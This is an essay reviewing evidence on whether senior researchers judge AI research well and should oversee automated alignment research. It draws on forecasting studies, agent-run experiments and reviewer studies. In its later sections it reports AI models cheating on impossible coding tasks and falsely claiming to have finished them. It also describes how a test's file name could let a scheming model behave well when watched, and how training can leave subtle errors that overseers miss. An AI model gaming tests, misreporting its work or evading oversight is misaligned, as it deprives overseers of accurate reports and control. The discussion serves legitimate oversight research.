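*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) took both its ideas and their results from published conference papers, whereas the proposals in TASTE had no known results. The task was to read descriptions of two competing ideas, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules, and predict which had performed better on most of a set of standard tests.

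Wen and colleagues recruited 25 specialists in language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Each of 45 pairs was judged by five specialists who knew its topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes per pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), about the same as chance. An AI model that the researchers had trained for the task was right on 29 (64.4 percent).

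With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35 to 63 percent, and the seven-pair gap between them and the model could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues also describe these pairs as a challenging subset. The model scored 77 percent on the full set of 1,585 pairs but did worse on these, so the experts might also have done better on more typical pairs.

The best specialist on each topic scored 60.0 percent, but Wen and colleagues identified them by their scores on the same pairs. If five people each guess on nine pairs, the luckiest will get about 69 percent right on average. The 60 percent figure is therefore not evidence that some of the specialists had skill.

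The specialists' answers matched the majority's 75 percent of the time. That is not far above the 69 percent that five people would reach by tossing coins, since each person's vote helps to decide the majority. Wen and colleagues also report that the experts often wrongly preferred mathematically complex ideas to simpler, better ones.

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for expertise are reliable signs and good feedback. Before training, GPT-4.1, the model that Wen and colleagues used, did barely better than guessing. After they trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs with the correct answers, its accuracy rose to 77 percent on later ideas, so the descriptions must contain signs that predict which idea will work. Researchers may have failed to learn these signs for lack of feedback, since they rarely see the results of thousands of comparisons.

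Authors usually report that their own new idea beats older ones, so a model could get some of its accuracy by recognizing the newer idea instead of the better one. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy depended little on which idea was newer. They also tested the model on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, where it scored 63.6 percent, but that sample is too small to rule out guessing.

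Later work supports the claim that models can learn the task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a separate set of 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of AI methods. A small model trained on most of these pairs scored 77.1 percent, while GPT-5, a much stronger general model without that training, scored 61.1 percent. This makes it more likely that ideas contain real signs of whether they will succeed, but it does not show how well human experts would judge a larger and more typical set of pairs.

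### Whether human ideas improve AI-run research

Experts could also contribute by choosing a promising direction and leaving the experiments to AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Teams of AI agents tried to train unwanted behaviours, such as deception or flattery, out of small language models. For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour and received a score on several standard tests.

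For comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas for fixing seven of the behaviours. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. For all seven behaviours, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved the results on every test and preserved the model's general abilities.

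The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had one attempt at each idea and never saw a result, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150. A researcher who could run even ten experiments might have fixed an idea that failed the first time.

The comparison of starting points is fairer. Chen and colleagues launched 30 runs in which the agents began with a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. In a further test on one behaviour, the researchers gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. These teams explored more widely at first, but within about 20 attempts they had converged on similar methods, and they scored no higher than teams without human ideas.

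Chen and colleagues caution that this does not test whether human ideas help, since the agents in both groups had read the same largely human-written scientific literature. The instructions also let the agents abandon the human idea after a fair try. Still, the result suggests that when each attempt takes half an hour and produces a reliable score, an expert's choice of starting point adds little, because the agents soon discover what works.

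Human judgment still mattered in choosing the tests. Chen and colleagues let agents work towards a single test of whether a model resists malicious instructions hidden in text. The highest-scoring method closed 71 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On two related tests they had not worked towards, the same method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. Someone who trusted the first score would have accepted a method that did not solve the problem.

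### Experts who rejected AI-made research

Many research questions have no such score. Kirgis and colleagues asked AI agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could not see the original papers. They had six days, $3,000 for the use of an AI model, and computing power for experiments. One of each original paper's authors then graded the agents' paper on the same question as a conference reviewer would.

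Both graders rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the first paper, found the choice of experiments bizarre and suspected that the agents had picked them after seeing the results. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second, objected that the agents had committed "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy" by trying a few unsuccessful signals and concluding that no useful signal existed.

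AI reviewers raised many of the same faults as the experts. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, and its final comments closely resembled the experts'. The main difference was that the experts treated the use of hand-picked examples as one of the most damaging problems, whereas the AI reviews mentioned it among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Knowing which of 20 criticisms is fatal may be an important part of expert judgment, and counting detected errors would not measure it.

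The graders knew that AI had produced the papers, and each had spent months on a different answer to the same question, so they may have been harsher than usual. But some faults took no expertise to spot. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one had no figures in its main text, compared with 15 in the original. The agents also produced no good paper, so a grader who rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, the AI reviewers' rejections don't show that those reviewers can recognize quality.

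Before the experiment, 12 of the study's coauthors, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, predicted how the agents would do.

| Possible outcome | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The paper earns at least a weak recommendation to accept | Median chance of 30% | Neither paper did |
| Some findings interest the original authors | Median chance of 60% | Both papers had minor ones |
| The agents take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected it | They did |
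| The agents get stuck on technical errors they can't fix | 9 of 11 expected it | They did not |
| The final paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 expected it | Both were too long |

The coauthors' predictions were broadly right about the quality of the research but wrong about the engineering, because the agents fixed nearly every technical problem themselves. The individual predictions varied widely, though, and two papers are too few to measure anyone's forecast accuracy.

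The research group Epoch AI has graded a broader range of work by hand. In October 2026 it gave six AI models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the standards it expects of human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65 percent.

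In November, Epoch tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of standard tests. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The graders may have noticed weaknesses that the standard tests miss, or may have applied a stricter standard.

### A test of senior and junior judges

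None of these studies compares senior with junior judges. The closest evidence from AI research is the work on conference reviewers, such as the ICML 2020 trial in which carefully selected novices earned higher ratings than the main pool. Baig and colleagues studied only people with four years' experience or less, and did not report whether agreement varied with years in the field. The specialists in Wen and colleagues' study had published between 2 and 90 papers each, a range wide enough for a comparison, but the published results don't show whether accuracy varied with experience. Even if they did, each specialist's score would be based on only about nine pairs, which makes it a very noisy measure of individual skill.

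The experiment by Chen and colleagues has produced much of the material for a better study. Before each of about 1,600 attempts, an agent wrote a short paper explaining the method and the reasons for it, and could not change the text once the score was known. Researchers could read two of these papers and predict which method scored higher. The scores are objective, and the researchers would be unlikely to have seen them before.

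A study could have 30 researchers with less than three years' experience and 30 with more than ten each judge the same 50 pairs. At nine minutes per pair, this would take each person about seven and a half hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, the total would be about $68,000. If true accuracy varies by around 5 percentage points from person to person, the study would have a good chance of detecting a 6-point difference between the groups.

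The study should record citations and rank separately from years of practice, and ask participants how well they know each topic. Comparing their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar topics, as DellaVigna and Pope did with economists, would show whether subject expertise helps. Few people have worked on AI safety for ten years, so most of the senior group would have to come from other parts of machine learning. Without this comparison, their unfamiliarity with AI safety could hide a benefit of experience.

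A second part could test judgment of finished work. The same researchers would review a mix of sound and flawed papers, some by humans and some by AI, without knowing which were which. They would name the most serious fault in each paper and decide whether to accept it. The organizers would need to determine beforehand which papers were sound, for example by repeating the experiments. They would also need to count wrongly rejected papers as well as missed flaws.

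## Whether senior researchers should be relied on to oversee automated research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build them intend, and some developers and researchers want AI agents to do a growing share of it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that building very powerful AI safely may take a huge amount of research, and human researchers are slow and few. If AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety research still depends on people, safety research may fall behind. Carlsmith therefore suggests aiming first for AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

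Automating alignment research only works if someone can tell good alignment research from bad. Otherwise developers can't train AI agents to do it well, or know whether they have succeeded. Anthropic, which has used its Claude models for such research, calls measuring the research's success "enormously challenging".

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how the human role in research would change. At first, AI agents run experiments while people choose the research directions and combine the results to assess whether the next AI system is safe. Later, agents also propose directions and write the assessments, while people evaluate this work and decide how to divide resources, much as a funding body does. A wrong conclusion about safety at either stage could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system.

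It may seem natural to give this job to senior researchers. A sceptic could object with an argument that has four premises:

1. Oversight consists largely of judging proposals, results and write-ups.
2. More years, higher rank and short training have not raised the measured quality of such judgments.
3. The measures capture what oversight needs.
4. Alignment research offers no better conditions for learning to judge than the fields already studied.

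### How much of oversight is judgment

An overseer doesn't have to assess every paper directly. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who can't check a string theory textbook may still trust it because physics professors wrote it. Similarly, an overseer might trust an AI agent because of how it was trained, how it behaves on tasks with known answers, or what researchers find when they examine its internal workings. An overseer who relied on this evidence would need less skill at judging papers.

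But someone also has to judge the evidence about the process, and that evidence is itself research. People have less such evidence for AI agents than for their colleagues. A laboratory head usually has good reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, and Carlsmith points out that such assurance is harder to get for an AI.

The Decoder reported a case that shows the judgments an overseer has to make. Two human researchers spent seven days on methods for training a strong AI model with a weaker one as its teacher. They recovered 23 percent of the difference in performance between the two models. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on one of its production models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. An overseer who saw only the 97 percent result would have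 had to judge whether the method would work on a larger model, or at least insist on testing it there.

The sceptic's description fits most of an overseer's job but leaves out some important work other than judging research, such as securing computing time, stopping a project that colleagues want to continue, or answering for a bad decision.

### Experts tested on questions with known answers

The earlier studies of reviewers found little sign that years of experience or rank improve judgment, but they relied on editors' ratings, which are noisy and might hide a real benefit. Two studies in other fields avoid this problem by asking experts factual questions and checking the answers.

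*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested 123 experts in medicine, ecology and related fields at six workshops. After brief introductions, the participants rated how well each person would do on questions about their subject. These ratings, a measure of standing among colleagues, rose with years of experience (correlations of 0.49 to 0.84). Everyone then answered five to ten questions, some from unpublished experiments.

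Standing was not significantly related to accuracy in any of the workshops, but each had at most 25 participants, too few to detect a modest relationship. The six correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.39, where positive values mean that higher-status experts were more accurate. Their combined average is about 0.19, just short of statistical significance. With a correlation of that size, an institution that chose the higher-status of two experts would get the more accurate one about 56 percent of the time. The data therefore support the conclusion that standing is a poor guide to accuracy, but higher-status experts may have a small advantage, which Burgman and colleagues don't mention.

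Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to forecast 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a destructive starfish. Years of experience, age and academic title did not clearly predict accuracy. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were better at stating how uncertain they were, but publishing more brought no further benefit. Some involvement in research may therefore help, even if a long record adds little.

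Evidence from machine-learning conferences is mixed. At ICML 2020, editors rated invited reviewers slightly above volunteers, but Goldberg and colleagues report that NeurIPS found no such advantage that year for invited reviewers over authors recruited to review. A large benefit from years or rank looks unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. The evidence on training is narrower, because it mostly concerns workshops, feedback and light mentoring.

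### What the measures leave out

Editors' ratings are a poor measure of the quality of oversight. Bruce and colleagues question whether some of the rating scales are valid, and none of the studies they reviewed compared recommendations to reject a paper with the quality of the published research. The questions in the forecasting studies have clear answers, but most are about single experiments or measurements.

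Overseers of alignment research also have to combine many results, and this is easy to get wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten depend on the same doubtful theory of how AI systems behave, together they may provide little more evidence than one paper would.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an overseer initially puts the chance that a system is scheming at 50 percent. Each of ten papers reports a test that always clears an honest system and clears a scheming one half the time. If the tests miss scheming independently of each other, ten clear results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1 percent. If they all catch it or all miss it together, the chance is still 33 percent. A reviewer who checked the papers one by one could find nothing wrong with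 any of them in either case.

None of the studies of reviewers and forecasters tested this skill or the ability to recognize that a whole research programme is measuring the wrong thing.

Editors' ratings, forecasts and factual questions measure very different things, and none shows a large advantage for senior people. This supports the sceptic, because at least one of them would probably have shown such an advantage if long experience improved judgment in general. But Kahneman and Klein argue that expertise can be narrow, so experience could help people weigh a body of evidence without helping them predict how fast people press buttons. The weakest part of the sceptic's argument is therefore the claim that these measures capture what oversight needs. This weakness doesn't favour senior researchers, because nobody has shown that they are better at the unmeasured tasks.

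### Whether overseers can learn from alignment research

Kahneman and Klein argue that people learn to judge well only if their field has reliable signs and gives them good feedback. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks safe feedback on the question that matters most. Developers can't release a possibly dangerous system to find out whether their assessment was right, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

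Carlsmith is more optimistic about much of the field. In some alignment research, success is measured by a single number, such as how often a model deceives its users. A larger part resembles ordinary science, where researchers interpret experiments and test their interpretations with new ones. Only conceptual work, such as describing threats that don't exist yet, has to be judged mainly by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith thinks people have been fairly good at evaluating ordinary science but much worse at evaluating conceptual work.

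But a field can have a much better record than the individuals in it. As Bowkis and colleagues note, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and it took new experiments and a new theory to change their minds. Many leading physicists were wrong, but physics still advanced because later work exposed the mistake. Carlsmith's optimism about empirical alignment research is therefore compatible with doubts about any particular senior researcher.

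The sceptic's claim about learning conditions is mostly true of conceptual work, but too strong for experiments that give results within hours. People who direct those experiments could get far more feedback than a journal reviewer, especially if they write down their predictions beforehand. But they would mainly learn which methods raise a score, and might never find out whether the score measures safety.

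If frequent feedback improves judgment, the most senior researchers may not have the best judgment. Alignment is a young field, and many of the senior researchers who might oversee it built their reputations in other areas. A researcher who has predicted the results of 500 agent experiments in a year and checked those predictions may have learned more about such experiments than a professor with 30 years of experience in another part of machine learning.

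### Two different conclusions

A sceptic could conclude from these premises that seniority is poor evidence of good oversight, or could make the much stronger claim that experience is worthless for oversight. The table shows what each conclusion requires.

| Premise | Seniority is poor evidence of good oversight | Experience is worthless for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight is largely judgment | Judgment must be a major part of the job | Experience must not help with any other part |
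| Years, rank and short training do not raise measured judgment | Years and rank must predict little | Practice must have no benefit at all |
| The measures capture what oversight needs | The measured skills must matter | No important skill can be missing |
| Alignment offers no better conditions for learning | There must be no evidence that senior people have learned much more | Nobody can learn from experience in the field |

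There is fairly good evidence for the modest conclusion that an institution should not treat rank or a long career as proof that someone will oversee AI research well. Even if the existing measures miss the most important skills, the institution still has no good evidence that senior people have them.

The studies do not rule out small benefits from experience, and they provide almost no evidence on how some experience compares with none. Reviewers may also gain skill over time but put in less effort, so that the ratings of their reviews don't show the gain. If so, an overseer with enough time and a strong reason to be careful might do better than those ratings suggest.

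### What senior researchers may add

The best-supported argument for relying on senior researchers is that many of them know a subject deeply. NIH panels judged applications better when a member worked in the applicant's field. Many senior researchers can also remember why an approach failed ten years ago, even if nobody published the failure. But this argument favours senior researchers only on topics they know well, and a junior specialist may know a topic better than a famous researcher from another area.

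Senior researchers may also be better at choosing a research direction. Bowkis and colleagues list this among the tasks that people find hard to judge, because it involves deciding whether a project is worthwhile and whether the whole programme is broad enough. A human's first choice matters little when agents can test many directions quickly, but a bad choice matters much more if each project takes six months or nobody can score the result. No study has yet shown whether senior researchers choose better in those circumstances.

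Accountability is a separate reason to rely on senior researchers. A laboratory needs someone with the authority to stop a release, and an established scientist may find it easier than a new employee to resist pressure to meet a deadline. But the person who takes responsibility doesn't have to be the best judge of the research. A senior researcher could make the final decision after seeing the independent verdicts of people who had done well on tests of research judgment.

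Callaham and Tercier suggest that skill in reviewing may be as hard to define and teach as common sense. If so, senior researchers may have useful abilities that no questionnaire or short test has measured. But junior researchers may have them too, so this possibility is more a reason to develop better tests than to defer to senior researchers.

### Why errors made by AI may be harder to catch

Current AI systems make many errors that people can recognize. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from earlier in 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29 percent of cases. They expect errors in AI research to become harder to find than those in human research, even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone.

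Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which can remove the errors reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of obvious errors and 10 percent of subtle ones. In a set of papers with ten of each, they find ten errors and miss ten. If training removes all the obvious errors but leaves the subtle ones, they find one and miss nine. The papers now look almost perfect to reviewers, even though they miss nearly as many errors as before. If training also turns some obvious errors into subtle ones, the number they miss could rise.

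AI agents may also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested and lead it to behave well. A reviewer who has spent decades checking statistics may not think to check file names.

Agents built from the same model may make the same mistakes, so agreement among their papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent research groups. The agents can also produce more work than people have time to read carefully. Eventually, some of their arguments may be too unfamiliar for anyone to follow.

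Senior researchers may have learned from reading thousands of human papers that careless writing often goes with careless experiments. This probably helps them less with automated research, because an AI agent can write a polished paper about a badly designed experiment. If developers train agents on senior researchers' approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that senior researchers miss.

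The same problems make deep subject expertise more valuable, because overseers who can't judge a paper by how it looks have to check its substance. To catch the file-name mistake, for example, they have to know how language models respond to clues that they are being tested. People who work with current models every day are most likely to know this, whatever their rank. This reasoning is plausible, but nobody has compared senior and junior overseers on errors made by AI.

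### Choosing overseers by test

Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify accurate experts is to test them. The ICML 2020 organizers did something similar when they chose novice reviewers by the quality of a trial review. A laboratory could give each candidate overseer pairs of proposals or experiments, ask which had the better result, and compare the answers with the actual results.

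The difficulty is that a short test can't distinguish modest skill from luck. Suppose a candidate's true accuracy is p, and guessing would be right half the time. The number of judgments needed is roughly:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent significance level for a two-sided test. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the skill if it exists. For a judge who is right 65 percent of the time, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.40, or 1.38. Dividing by 0.15 gives about 9.2, which squared is about 85 judgments. The table shows the number of judgments needed at other levels of accuracy and the time each test would take at nine minutes per judgment, the average for the language-processing specialists who compared research ideas.

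| True accuracy | Judgments needed | Time at nine minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 117 hours |
| 60% | 194 | 29 hours |
| 65% | 85 | 13 hours |
| 70% | 47 | 7 hours |
| 80% | 20 | 3 hours |

Thirteen hours is a reasonable amount of time to spend choosing someone for an important job. But the judgments may be harder than this example assumes. The agreement Baig and colleagues found between safety researchers would fit an accuracy of about 62 percent, which would take about 134 judgments to detect.

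A candidate would need about 52 correct answers out of 85 to pass. If 40 people guessed every answer, about one would pass, so the laboratory should use new questions to retest those who pass. Even an inconclusive test can be useful. If one candidate's true accuracy is 70 percent and another's is 60 percent, the more accurate one will score higher on 85 questions about nine times in ten.

MATS, an AI safety fellowship, has already tried a scored test of research judgment. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an exercise in which 393 applicants for its summer 2026 programme assessed an imaginary research direction. Mentors later ranked 47 percent of those who got the top grade as candidates they might take, compared with 12 percent of those graded below expectations. The test predicted the rankings about as well as a score based on applicants' research and technical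 skills. The two scores were almost unrelated, so using both may work better than using either alone.

Neither was a strong predictor. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher test score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63 percent of the time. The mentors' choices don't show who went on to do good research, and the mentors could apparently see the scores, which may have influenced them. The fellowship marked 24 of the 393 applicants as having cheated with AI, and their average score was about as high as the top group's, so a laboratory would need to supervise its tests.

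### Where the answers could come from

A scored test needs answers that the candidates don't already know. Unpublished experiments are the simplest source, and a laboratory that runs thousands of automated experiments will have plenty. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research projects to test AI agents, provided the results came out after the agents' training data ended. The same projects could test people who haven't read the results. Project records would also allow harder questions, such as what the team should have done next after a confusing result.

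Bowkis and colleagues also propose tasks that a specialist can check but a non-specialist finds difficult. These would be useful for comparing methods of oversight, because a non-specialist judging a specialist's work is in a similar position to a person judging research by a more capable AI. The specialists might be wrong, so their answers are less reliable than an experimental result.

Citation data are easier to obtain, but they are a poor guide to the quality of research. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure AI models' research taste, tests how well they predict how quickly papers will gain citations, and its developers suspect that this is a flawed measure. An overseer chosen for predicting citations well might merely be good at predicting what is fashionable.

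All these sources favour questions that someone can settle within months. A laboratory could learn who predicts experiments well without learning who can judge a safety assessment that nobody can check until it is too late. Testing researchers' predictions still gives more direct evidence of their judgment than a job title does, but it doesn't fully measure their ability to oversee research.

A laboratory could add to this evidence by continuing to check overseers after appointing them. Callaham and Tercier recommend that nearly all journals routinely rate their reviews, because reviewers' backgrounds predict so little about the quality of their reviews. EASE's *Performance of scientific peer reviewers* (2011), a summary from an editors' association, adds that journals should send more work to their best reviewers. A laboratory could record each overseer's verdicts and confidence, then repeat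 a random sample of the experiments the overseer had accepted or rejected.

### Panels, discussion and drills

Averaging several people's independent forecasts of the button-pressing experiment made them more accurate, and voting can help overseers in the same way. If judges are each right 65 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority verdict will be right 72 percent of the time with three judges and 76 percent with five.

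But a majority vote can also be less accurate than a single judge. If an error is convincing enough that each of five judges is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 41 percent of the time. AI systems trained on human approval may tend to produce such errors. The five-person panels of language-processing specialists did no better than chance at predicting which research ideas would work, perhaps because their members shared the same mistaken preferences. A panel should therefore include people with different training and methods, because five professors from the same field may overlook the same problem.

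Adding AI judges would be cheap but may not add much independent judgment. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a position paper, compares human and AI reviews at a large machine-learning conference and finds that the AI reviewers agreed with one another too much. They also gave higher scores to papers that a language model had rewritten to change the style but not the science.

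Structured discussion has a better record on factual questions. In the reef study, participants made private estimates, saw and discussed the estimates of others in their group, and then privately revised their own. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The eight groups had five to nine members each, and the final averages of six of them were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. Combining the estimates of all 58 remaining participants worked no better than combining those of a typical small group, so a laboratory may not need large panels.

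Burgman and colleagues also found that accuracy improved after discussion at all six workshops. Neither study had a comparison group that reconsidered the questions without discussing them, so part of the improvement may have come from having more time to think. Much of the largest improvement in the reef study came from clarifying what a question meant.

The evidence on discussion is less clear for research proposals. Baig and colleagues attribute part of the rise in agreement among safety researchers to discussion, but the higher agreement figure also counts only judgments made with strong confidence, so the effect of discussion alone is uncertain. Many of the disagreements were about what was important or how future AI would behave, which nobody in the room could look up. Discussion should help most when one person knows a relevant fact or has noticed an ambiguity that the others missed.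 Asking for private answers before and after discussion, as the reef study did, also keeps the most senior person from setting the group's view at the start.

Planted-error drills could both test overseers and give them practice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team use an AI agent to hide errors in research papers while another team, with its own AI help, tries to find them. Overseers could then see at once what they had missed. The drills should also include sound papers, to reveal false alarms, and real mistakes by agents as the laboratory discovers them. The gains may be modest, since training had only a small lasting effect on error detection in the *BMJ* trial, but those reviewers took a single course rather than regular drills.

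Bowkis and colleagues doubt that better selection, training or structured discussion will be enough, because they think human judgment is too limited for the hardest questions. They favor methods that divide a hard question into parts that are easier to judge, such as having two AI systems debate a claim until they narrow the dispute to a single point. But experts will still disagree about some of those parts, so even these methods will need people who have shown that they can judge well.
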